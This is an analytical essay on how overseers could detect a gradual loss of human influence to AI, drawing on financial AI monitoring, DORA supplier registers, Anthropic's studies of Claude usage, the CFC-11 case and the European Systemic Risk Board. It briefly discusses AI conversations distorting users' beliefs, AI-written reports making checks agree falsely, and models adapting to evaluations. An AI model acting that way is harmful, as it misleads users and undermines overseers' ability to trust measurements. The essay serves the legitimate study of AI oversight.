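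Voluntary reporting is common in finance. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members about how they monitor AI. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), describes 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the authorities' reporting schemes were voluntary for firms, and respondents named selection bias as a problem. One authority got a very high response to a voluntary survey, which it credited to asking simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly.

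A common form also needs common definitions. Some authorities use the EU's definition of AI or that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), some have their own, and a few have none. Firms also classify models differently. One bank may report a model it bought and modified as "third-party", while another may report a similar model as "internally developed". The reported share of outside AI could therefore fall because banks changed their labels, even if they still relied on the same suppliers.

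### Registers that name suppliers

A pooled average can show that organisations are changing, but not that they all rely on the same company. To find this out, overseers need the names of the companies each organisation relies on. DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). These registers have already produced a result that no firm could have reached alone.

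*The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gave national authorities until 30 April 2025 to send their firms' registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the European supervisors then worked with national authorities from all these sectors to assess each provider. They considered how important the provider was to the financial system, whether firms used it for critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Providers that the supervisors judged critical could object before the final decision.

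The supervisors published the list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 providers, including cloud, data centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reported that the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were on the list. A bank that used Amazon's servers already knew that it did, but the combined registers could show how many other firms used them, and for which functions.

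The number had apparently not changed by September 2026, when ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026) described a list of 19. Under Britain's separate scheme, the Treasury named five more suppliers in November 2026, bringing its total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

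Supervisors can demand information from the EU's critical providers, investigate them and inspect their premises. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes a non-binding agreement between EU and British supervisors to share what they learn. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' power over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

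DORA exists to keep financial services running, so its registers are much better at showing which suppliers firms depend on than which decisions they have delegated. A register might show that a bank buys its credit scoring from a particular company, but not whether the bank's staff ever reject a score. In July 2026, the supervisors issued a statement on how firms should manage the technology risks of advanced AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement is addressed to financial firms and places no new legal duties on AI suppliers.

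A register of contracts can also miss AI that firms use without a contract. The FSB notes that firms often use pre-trained models this way. A bank could download a publicly available model, run it on its own computers and have no AI supplier to report. If a hundred banks downloaded the same model, they would all share its flaws, but a search for common suppliers might find nothing.

Counting customers isn't enough to identify the suppliers that matter. Imagine that one company's AI writes marketing copy for 60 banks, which could replace it within a week. Another company's AI assesses loan applications for 20 banks, which would need 18 months to move to a competitor. The marketing company has three times as many customers, but the loan company's failure would do far more damage. The FSB therefore suggests several kinds of indicator, including:

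- for concentration, the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers, and each provider's market share;
- for criticality, the number of critical AI applications that come from outside, and the AI services that firms list in their recovery plans;
- for substitutability, the cost and time of switching to another service, and the number of competitive providers.

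The FSB also suggests counting how many of the largest institutions rely on outside AI for critical operations. These indicators would supply much of the information on dependence that the American and British government schemes lack.

The FSB's indicator, however, measures substitutability, or how quickly a firm could move from one AI service to another, rather than reversibility. If ten companies sold interchangeable loan models, a bank could switch between them in a day and score well, even if it no longer employed anyone who could assess a loan. An overseer concerned with human influence would also have to ask how long the bank would need to return the work to people, and check that other banks weren't counting on the same people.

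Authorities have made more progress in listing suppliers than in assessing how much each one matters. Only a few authorities in the FSB's survey appeared to assess criticality, mostly by relying on firms' own judgement, and the FSB found little evidence that any had examined in depth how easily suppliers could be replaced. Some of the best public figures come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside companies had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material, which suggests that in 2024 they mostly kept outside AI away from their most important work.

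The survey found even less monitoring of correlated behaviour. Banks that use the same model might sell the same assets at the same moment, or refuse the same applicants. Shared refusals bear directly on human influence. A person whom one bank turns down can usually try another, but if every bank relied on the same model, they might all give her the same answer.

Few authorities collected any data on this, and the FSB says that no direct measures are available yet. It proposes proxies, such as the number of firms that use each popular model. It also says there is still little evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets, so the problem that authorities may be neglecting could be small. One working paper it cites found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume and price volatility. An outage takes the tool away from all its users at once, so it can expose a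 common dependence that no firm has reported.

The FSB left longer-term changes in market structure and the wider economy out of its report because their consequences for financial stability were unclear. That is reasonable for a body concerned with financial crises, but it means a financial system could do well on all the FSB's indicators and still leave people with less say over who gets credit.

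### Usage data from AI developers

An AI developer can observe nurses, bankers, officials and people at home using the same product, so it can see some of the private delegation that no organisation reports. *Who's in Charge?* is the most direct attempt so far to search records of this use for disempowerment. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a third, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

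They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A more capable one rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three kinds of risk:

- The conversation might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- The AI might replace the user's moral judgement, as when someone trusts only its ethical guidance.
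- The user might hand over actions that ought to express personal values, as when someone sends a partner messages that the AI has written word for word.

Distorted beliefs were the most common severe rating, but they appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. A clinic whose patients had 1,000 conversations with Claude would expect to find fewer than one case, so it would have little chance of discovering the pattern, but the developer could. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that the same rate would mean 76,000 severe cases a day if there were 100 million daily conversations.

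These are ratings of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or did next. The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so.

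The large sample keeps the random error in these estimates small. For distorted beliefs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.045% to 0.052%. But AI raters produced all the ratings, so the errors may again be correlated, and adding conversations wouldn't remove a consistent mistake. In tests, more than 95% of the main rater's judgements were within one level of a human's. This is good agreement, but the rater could still confuse "moderate" with "severe".

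The risk also seems to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025, as moderate or severe ratings became more common among conversations with user feedback. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback. Users also gave the riskier conversations more approval than average, so a developer that monitored only customer satisfaction would have had no warning.

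Even a perfect count of these cases would not measure gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* studies what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It contrasts this with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a more permanent and structural loss in which people have fewer ways to influence the economy, culture and the state, however clearly they think.

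Harm from a person's conversations with AI and a loss of human influence over institutions can each occur without the other. Someone appealing the loss of a benefit might understand her position perfectly and use Claude to write exactly the letter she wants. If an AI system then rejects the appeal and no official can overrule it, she has lost influence, although nothing in her conversation looks wrong. Conversely, a man might ruin his marriage by following a chatbot's advice in a country where people still run every important institution.

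Lost skills show the same difference. By the paper's definition, people who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have satellite navigation are not disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That is sensible for an individual, but losing a skill can matter to a society even if no user feels worse off, because institutions may need people with that skill to take decisions back from AI. The researchers also couldn't follow one person's growing reliance from week to week, because privacy limits confined them to single transcripts.

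Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation at work. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programming, than in ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

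About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest because they used the products to make different things. For a blog post, the typical user exchanged messages with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. Without separating the two causes, readers could mistake a change in the mix of tasks for a change in how much people delegate.

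An earlier edition, from January 2026, divided Claude's use into automation and augmentation, in which a person learns, refines the work or gets feedback. Anthropic found augmentation in just over half of conversations on its consumer site, while automation dominated the traffic from software that connects directly to Claude. When a business builds its own product on such a connection, Anthropic may see a request to assess a claim without knowing whether an official will review the answer.

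For the June edition, Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 people. Those whose use of Claude was most automated were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They may be right, but the sample doesn't represent the public, since around 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. If Boudreaux is right that losing influence would feel like relief, the respondents' optimism is also weak evidence that they are keeping theirs.

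A developer learns much more when it can also see the organisation around the AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company and found that, by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which may be a good use of their time but is different from checking the work itself. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy, but it could also be a poor guide, since few employers make the AI they use or have reorganised their work so thoroughly around it.

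No developer sees the whole of society. If the people who delegated most moved from Claude to a competitor, the Economic Index would show delegation falling even though the country's total stayed the same. Several developers could pool their figures, but they would have to agree on what counts as autonomy, and someone who used three chatbots might be counted as three people. Developers also choose which results to publish and have a commercial interest in how those results look. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering findings about its product.

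### Changing the questions

A critic of experimentalist governance could object that all three methods find only what someone thought to look for. If a form covers only errors, for example, organisations will report only errors. If gradual disempowerment is as unfamiliar as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the first forms will probably contain the wrong questions, and thousands of organisations will answer them every year.

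Experimentalists reply that the form is provisional, because peers who compare reports may notice something its designers didn't foresee and add a question about it.

Suppose a group of hospitals reports how often staff override an AI system that plans when patients go home. Two of them have the same override rate, but at a review meeting they discuss a recent outage. One coped well, while at the other the younger nurses had never planned a discharge by hand and didn't know where to start. The reports hadn't covered this, so the group adds a question about how many staff have planned a discharge without AI in the past year. In the next reports, the number is low almost everywhere.

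Real examples are more modest. The FSB's respondents noticed that firms were describing the same kind of modified model in different ways, a problem that is hard to see from inside one firm. Most planned to expand their data collection, some by standardising what firms must report. Anthropic has revised its index more quickly. Anthropic (2026) added five groups of measures in January, including how much autonomy users gave Claude. By June it had concluded that chat transcripts no longer captured how people were using AI, and it replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones. Because Anthropic made these changes alone, they show that a measure can keep up with a changing technology, but they don't show that peers will discover a loss nobody expected.

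For the reply to work, reports need room for unexpected answers. In the hospital example, the override rates were identical and the discovery came from conversation. Several of the FSB's respondents likewise found that they had to talk to firms to make sense of the figures. This is in tension with another of their recommendations, to cut surveys down to a few high-value questions. Shorter forms would get more replies and reduce selection bias, but they would also leave less room for unexpected answers. Overseers could ask everyone a few fixed questions and have longer discussions with a random selection.

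Peers also have to differ in some way that reveals the problem. If both hospitals had coped equally badly with the outage, staff might have blamed the outage and investigated no further. A hospital that still plans some discharges by hand is therefore valuable to the others as a comparison, even if its costs are higher.

The people who notice a pattern need enough detail to investigate it, and the power to change the reporting form. DORA's annual overviews of incidents are anonymous and contain only totals. This protects firms, but a bank that reads an overview can't tell which other banks had a similar failure. Supervisors hold the individual reports, so they would have to compare them or bring the banks together.

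Revising the reporting form also takes time. Suppose reports covering 2027 arrive in 2028, and reviewers spot an unexpected pattern that year. They add a question to the form for 2029, receive the answers in 2030, and can measure the first yearly change in 2031. If people were losing 3% of their remaining decisions each year, they would have lost more than a tenth between 2027 and 2031, before anyone could measure the trend. Fewer than half of the authorities in the FSB's survey collected data annually, and none collected it more often. Continuous sampling like Anthropic's would shorten the wait considerably, if the revised measure ran alongside the old one long enough to link the two.

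Finally, a group of peers can revise only its own reporting form. The hospitals can't make banks report how many loan officers have assessed an application without AI in the past year. If loan officers were losing the same skill, the hospitals' discovery would help only if somebody passed it on to a financial supervisor who agreed to ask banks about it.

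## Checking local reports against independent measurement

If every organisation leaves the same thing out of its reports, overseers can't find the omission by combining the reports or comparing them with each other. They need an independent measurement, meaning an estimate of the aggregate that doesn't rely on those reports. Such a measurement once revealed a serious gap in the reports made under an environmental treaty that experimentalists often cite as a success.

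### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that damage it. In *Global Experimentalist Governance*, De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014) chose it as their example of experimentalism on a world scale. Countries report each year how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export, and they reassess the controls every four years with advice from expert panels.

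One of the controlled chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used mostly in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production from 2006 on, and the treaty required all production to stop by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk as less gas remained in them.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, compared this expectation with measurements of the air at remote sites. Their method rests on simple bookkeeping:

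Emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount present

The 2018 paper used an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, so the atmosphere destroys about 1.7% of its CFC-11 each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by about 0.8% a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 0.9%. Between 2014 and 2018 it fell by about 0.5% a year, so emissions must have replaced 1.2%. By this rough calculation, emissions rose by about a third. The paper's full model put the increase at 25%, give or take 13 percentage points, from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

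The concentration would also have fallen more slowly if the atmosphere had started destroying less of the gas. Montzka and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which was consistent with more gas escaping in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases carried by winds from eastern Asia. Simulations suggested that changes in the atmosphere could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

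Remote sites could show that global CFC-11 emissions had risen, but finding the source required stations downwind of it. Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues attributed about 60% of the global increase to that region, plus or minus 40 percentage points, in their assessment for the treaty's members, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021).

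Investigators also found evidence on the ground. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* describes how Chinese companies told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 and knew it was illegal. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings, but it agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

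Emissions then fell. The table gives the later estimates from a factsheet by NOAA (2021), the American atmospheric agency. They differ slightly from the 2018 figures because they allow more for variation in the atmosphere.

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| The high years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
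| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The increase began in 2013, scientists first reported it publicly in 2018, and emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019. For most of those six years, only a small group of scientists could have known about the problem. By 2019, according to Chipperfield and colleagues, the unreported production had added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes to emissions. They expect this to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. The delay would have been much longer if the high emissions had continued.

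The timing leaves it unclear whether publication ended the illegal production. Related chemicals in the air suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, and Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018, so some of the decline may have started for other reasons. But global emissions stayed high through 2018 and dropped sharply only afterwards, so the publicity may well have helped.

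Defenders of experimentalist governance could reasonably claim the case as a success, because NOAA credits the treaty's advisory structures with detecting the problem, and expert panels are part of the treaty's design. But the national reports, the closest equivalent to local reports on AI, contained no sign of the problem. Reviewers comparing countries' reports of near-zero production would have found nothing to investigate. Gaps in the atmospheric monitoring network also meant that nobody located the sources of the remaining emissions.

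Reports can also miss something when everybody follows the rules. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. They now project 3.6%, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Without new measures, these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. This delay is a long-range projection, so it isn't strictly comparable with the estimate for CFC-11, but a lawful exemption may do more damage than the secret production. Reporting schemes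 for AI have exemptions too. For example, US agencies may give less detail about ordinary office tools.

### What official surveys count

A monitoring station can't measure human influence, so the most obvious substitute is a probability survey, in which statisticians choose respondents at random from a list of the whole population. The sample can include organisations that would never volunteer a report, although some will refuse to answer.

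The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. By August the share had reached 22%, according to Census figures cited by Saeri and colleagues. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it rose from 33% in January to 42% in August.

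These figures would help show whether a reporting scheme was missing many AI users. But the survey's main question is only whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. A bakery that asked a chatbot to name a cake and an insurer whose AI settles every claim would each count as one user. If the bakery stopped using AI while the insurer dismissed its last claims assessor, the survey would record a fall in AI use. And once nearly every firm used AI for something, the figure would stay close to 100% however much more work they delegated to it.

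*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. The paper draws on extra questions about where in a business AI is used and for which of its workers' tasks. The answers come closer to measuring delegation, but they don't distinguish an insurer that uses AI to write letters about claims from one that lets it decide which claims to pay.

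The Census Bureau has also broadened its main question. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms planning to use AI within six months rose from about 9% at the start of 2025 to over 20% a year later. Some of that increase is probably real, but some may come from the broader question. Asking both versions for a while would separate the two effects.

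*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms said they used AI. The two figures needn't conflict, because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Some employees may also use AI without telling their managers, which a survey of firms would miss.

A survey of firms is therefore only partly independent of local reports. Random selection brings in firms that never report, but the same managers may answer the survey and write the reports, and they can't tell a statistician what they don't know. Even so, better questions would improve the answers. A survey could ask an employer, for example:

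- Think of the last ten job applicants you rejected. For how many did AI recommend the rejection, and for how many did a person read the application first?
- If your main AI system stopped working tomorrow, how much of its work could your present staff complete in the next week? When did they last do that work without it?

Questions to the public would provide a more independent check:

- In the past year, did an organisation make an important decision about you that you wanted changed? If so, did you reach a person who had the power to change it?
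- The last time you made a major decision about work, money or health, did you follow an AI system's advice? Did you consider any option that it hadn't suggested?

The first of these works even if respondents don't know AI was involved. The second could detect private delegation, which no organisation reports.

Such a survey could work with 10,000 people a year. Suppose 2,000 of them had wanted a decision changed. If the share of those 2,000 who reached someone with the power to change it fell from 60% to 55%, the drop would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A fall of one point a year would take about three years to detect, if detection requires a drop of twice the standard error. The survey still wouldn't show why the share had fallen. Budget cuts can make officials hard to reach even without AI, so researchers would need to compare organisations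 that had automated their decisions with similar ones that had not.

### Testing everyone's plans together

People may be sincere but wrong when they say what they could do without AI. A joint exercise tests their answers by asking many organisations to deal with the same problem at the same time.

The Bank of England ran an exercise of this kind for financial markets, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, and published the results in November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The Bank described a severe ten-day market shock and asked each firm what it would do. It then compared the responses and ran a second round in which firms could react to conditions that reflected one another's behaviour.

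The plans were not all compatible. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks against their government bonds, but banks were less willing to lend than the funds had assumed. Firms also planned to sell more sterling corporate bonds than other firms wanted to buy. A supervisor who read only one fund's plan could have found it sensible, because the flaw was in the fund's assumptions about what others would do.

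No money changed hands in the exercise, and the firms were still describing their own intentions. The Bank could therefore test their plans against one another, but not against what firms would do in a real panic. An exercise for AI could go further by having people do some of the work.

Suppose a hospital group, a bank and a benefits agency each make 1,000 decisions a day using AI from the same supplier. A joint withdrawal test would ask all three to work without that supplier. It could have three stages:

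1. Each organisation writes down how it would cope. Each says that its own staff could make 400 decisions a day and that it would hire 50 temporary workers, who could make ten each. All three therefore expect to manage 900 decisions, or 90% of their normal work.
2. The organisers compare the plans. All three intend to hire from the same agency, which can supply only 60 workers in total. Together, the organisations could make 1,800 decisions out of 3,000, or 60%.
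3. Staff try to do the work. They are out of practice, and each organisation's staff complete 250 decisions instead of 400. Even if the temporary workers perform as planned, the total is now 1,350, or 45%.

The second stage detects a shared fallback, like the pool of bed managers in the earlier example, and the third detects lost skills. An organisation that ran the test alone would discover lost skills but not a shared fallback. Testing several sectors together matters for the same reason, since banks might pass a test run only among banks while relying on workers whom hospitals would also need.

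Organisers would have to protect people during the test. They could use past or simulated cases where a delay might hurt someone, and withdraw the AI from real cases only when the stakes were low. They should also run part of the test for several weeks, because staff can get through a single day without the AI by working late. Independent reviewers would need to check the quality of the decisions, because otherwise an office could pass by approving everything.

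Organisations might prepare specially for the test. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A bank could similarly hire retired loan officers for the week of the exercise. Choosing the date at random would make this harder. But some preparation would be welcome, because a bank that trained its staff all year to pass would also be better able to take decisions back from AI.

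A withdrawal test measures dependence and part of reversibility, but organisations could do well on it even after people had lost influence in other ways. For example, the benefits agency's staff might process every claim by hand and on schedule while using eligibility rules that an AI system had written.

### The missing reference point

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can estimate the total amount from measurements at a few remote stations, and they know roughly from its chemistry how fast it should disappear. Human influence has no physical total that anyone can sample and no known rate at which it should change. A critic could therefore argue that surveys and joint exercises, however well designed, can't provide the independent check that atmospheric measurements provide for CFC-11.

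Kulveit and colleagues partly support the critic. They call for research to estimate the degree of disempowerment, but they point out that nobody has seen a society without the influence that comes from people's labour and thought, so no known society could serve as the zero on a scale.

Human influence also differs from a gas in that the people and systems involved can react to being measured. Gasser and colleagues argue that the tests used to oversee AI affect what they measure, since developers and even the models adapt to them. Surveys of human influence could have a similar problem. If the same AI system drafted a bank's report to its regulator and filled in the bank's Census form, the two would match whether or not they were true.

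Human influence has no physical total, but it might still be measurable. Inflation has no physical total either, and statisticians measure it by agreeing on a basket of goods and recording what the goods cost. An agreed set of questions about human influence could work similarly. However, a shopper can check the price of bread, and most people accept that bread belongs in the basket. Getting people to agree on how much a vote, a job and a right of appeal should each count would be much harder.

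Overseers can avoid part of this difficulty by looking for changes instead of trying to establish the right level. The scientists who studied CFC-11 were much surer that emissions had risen than of how high they would have been without the unreported production. NOAA's estimate of the excess in 2019 ranged from 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes because nobody knew exactly how fast the old foam was leaking. Overseers likewise don't need to know how much influence people should have over lending to notice that fewer borrowers can get a refusal reconsidered.

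Overseers would be more confident that human influence was declining if several different measures changed together. Suppose that three measures each give a warning in 60% of the years when human influence is declining and in 20% of the years when it isn't. If overseers initially think there is a 10% chance of a decline, a warning from one measure should raise this to 25%. Warnings from all three should raise it to 75%, provided that their errors are independent. If all three relied on the same faulty source and always gave the same answer, the figure would stay at 25%.

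Montzka and colleagues relied on this kind of agreement. A change in the atmosphere might have explained the slower decline in concentration, but it could not easily explain the growing difference between the hemispheres or the new pattern in Hawaii. For human influence, overseers could combine local reports, a survey of the public and a joint withdrawal test. Managers might exaggerate in their reports, survey respondents might misremember, and staff might rehearse for the test, but there is no obvious reason for all these errors to bias the results in the same direction.

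Gasser and colleagues similarly recommend using several measures that constrain one another, along with evaluators who have different incentives. They also want every major evaluation framework to expire unless somebody shows that it still works. An expiry rule makes sense for a benchmark that AI developers have learned to beat, but a measure of a slow loss of human influence has to last long enough to preserve its baseline.

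The most useful check may be to look for contradictions between two accounts of the same thing, which doesn't require defining human influence or calculating a total. In the CFC-11 case, countries reported almost no production, but scientists found gas in the air that somebody must have made. Overseers could look for smaller contradictions. Suppose benefits agencies report that an official with full authority reviews every appeal, but in a random survey only 40% of people who appealed say they ever dealt with anyone who could change the decision. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since an official can review an appeal without speaking to the claimant, but the difference is large enough to justify opening a sample of files.

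Comparing local reports with independent measurements works for claims that both can test, such as whether a person can overrule an AI system or whether staff can manage without one. It helps much less with agenda control, meaning control over which options people consider. Managers, the public and staff tested without the AI might all be choosing from the same AI-made short list, so their answers could agree perfectly without revealing the AI's influence.

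## Bodies that review several sectors together

When a survey contradicts the reports that organisations file, somebody has to notice, ask why and get an answer. If the same decline affects hospitals, banks and benefits offices, a regulator responsible for only one of them is badly placed to do this. The job calls for a cross-sector review body, which judges the combined state of several sectors. Finance has had such bodies for about fifteen years, because supervisors who watched individual firms failed to stop the 2008 financial crisis.

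### The letter to the Queen

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum of economists, officials, bankers and journalists to discuss her question. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009) summarizes their answers for her.

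"Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit," they wrote. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers mostly studied one slice of financial activity at a time. The Bank of England kept inflation low, as its mandate required, and low inflation gave no sign that the economy was overheating. Each risk may have been small, but together they formed connected imbalances over which no single authority had jurisdiction.

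The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had both warned before the crisis that markets were underestimating risk. But households had cheap credit, bankers had large bonuses and the government had high tax revenues, so few people wanted to listen. The crisis therefore involved two of the failures that could hide a loss of human influence. Nobody had combined the information well enough to see how large the danger was, and the people who received warnings did not act on them.

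The forum included officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks. Blaming a failure of "collective imagination" may have suited some of them, and other people wrote letters with different explanations. Still, there was a gap in jurisdiction, and governments were already trying to fill it. A second letter, *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (Besley and Hennessy, 2010), discussed how the government might look further ahead.

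### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Before the crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each firm was sound, which economists call microprudential supervision. Macroprudential supervision means assessing whether the financial system as a whole is sound. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

A bank that has lost money may sell some bonds to make itself safer, and its supervisor would probably approve. But if 20 banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price falls, all 20 lose more money, and they have to sell again. Each bank's supervisor could still find that the bank had acted prudently. A supervisor of the whole system would have asked how many banks held those bonds before the losses began.

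In April 2009, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed to add this second kind of oversight. The European Union set up both kinds in 2010. The three European Supervisory Authorities coordinate the supervision of firms, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the financial system as a whole. National authorities can impose binding limits on lenders, but the ESRB can only warn, advise and recommend, according to a review from France's central bank (Joyez, Massengo and colleagues, 2025, *European Systemic Risk Board*).

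### How the European Systemic Risk Board works

The ESRB has 78 member institutions and 37 voting members. Its founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), normally gives one vote to each of the 27 national central bank governors and two to the European Central Bank (ECB). Central bankers can therefore hold 29 of the 37 votes. The European Commission has one, the three European supervisory authorities have three, and the ESRB's advisory committees have four. Members must act in the interest of the whole Union, and none may hold a position in the financial industry or in a national government.

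This breadth is unusual, but every member organisation deals with finance or economic policy. They already share a vocabulary, and most have long records of the same quantities. An equivalent body for human influence would need to include the people who oversee hospitals, schools, courts and the media, who have much less in common.

The ESRB has immediate access to some detailed data, such as records of derivatives contracts. It has to request much of the data that the three supervisory authorities hold, and it normally receives totals that don't identify any firm. If it wants data on a particular firm, it must explain why that firm matters to the system, and the authority can ask for further justification before it has to comply.

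The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by four senior figures from the ESRB and the ECB, found this procedure slow. The authorities had eventually met every request, but during the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023, the ESRB couldn't get banks' and insurers' balance sheets in time to see how their problems were interacting. The reviewers asked for automatic access to the authorities' data. A 2025 amendment made it easier for authorities to share information they already have a legal right to, but kept the requirement to justify requests for data on individual firms.

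That requirement makes an unfamiliar kind of loss especially hard to find, because a body that must explain in advance why it needs a figure can only look where it already suspects something. The rule has a good reason behind it, since detailed data on firms can do harm if it leaks. A review body for AI would face the same conflict over records of medical decisions or benefit claims, and might resolve it by working with anonymous samples.

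The ESRB can respond to a serious risk in two main ways:

- A warning draws attention to the risk. A simple majority of the voting members present can issue one, and the recipient doesn't have to reply.
- A recommendation calls for specific action by a deadline and needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The recipient must either act or justify its inaction to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission.

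Breaking the second rule, known as "act or explain", brings embarrassment but no fine. If a recipient neither acts nor gives an adequate reason, the ESRB informs the Parliament and the Council, and the Parliament may hold a hearing if the recommendation was public.

### Whether its warnings changed anything

By the end of 2024, the ESRB had issued only four warnings. Three concerned housing markets and went to 18 countries between 2016 and 2021. The fourth, in September 2022, was a general warning about the financial system after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The ESRB reviewers accept that its effect is difficult to quantify.

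The housing warnings are the better test, because household debt builds up slowly and can look harmless for years. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Finland alerted to household debt* describes the warning Finland received in 2016. Finland's financial system faced no short-term threat, but the ESRB was worried about how much households were borrowing to buy homes. The proposed remedy was a better way to limit new housing loans based on what borrowers could afford to repay.

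All 18 countries tightened their rules after the warnings. Later assessments found the response adequate in eight countries and inadequate in ten, eight of which then received recommendations. Warnings alone were enough in fewer than half of the countries, even though they went to professional supervisors who could measure the problem.

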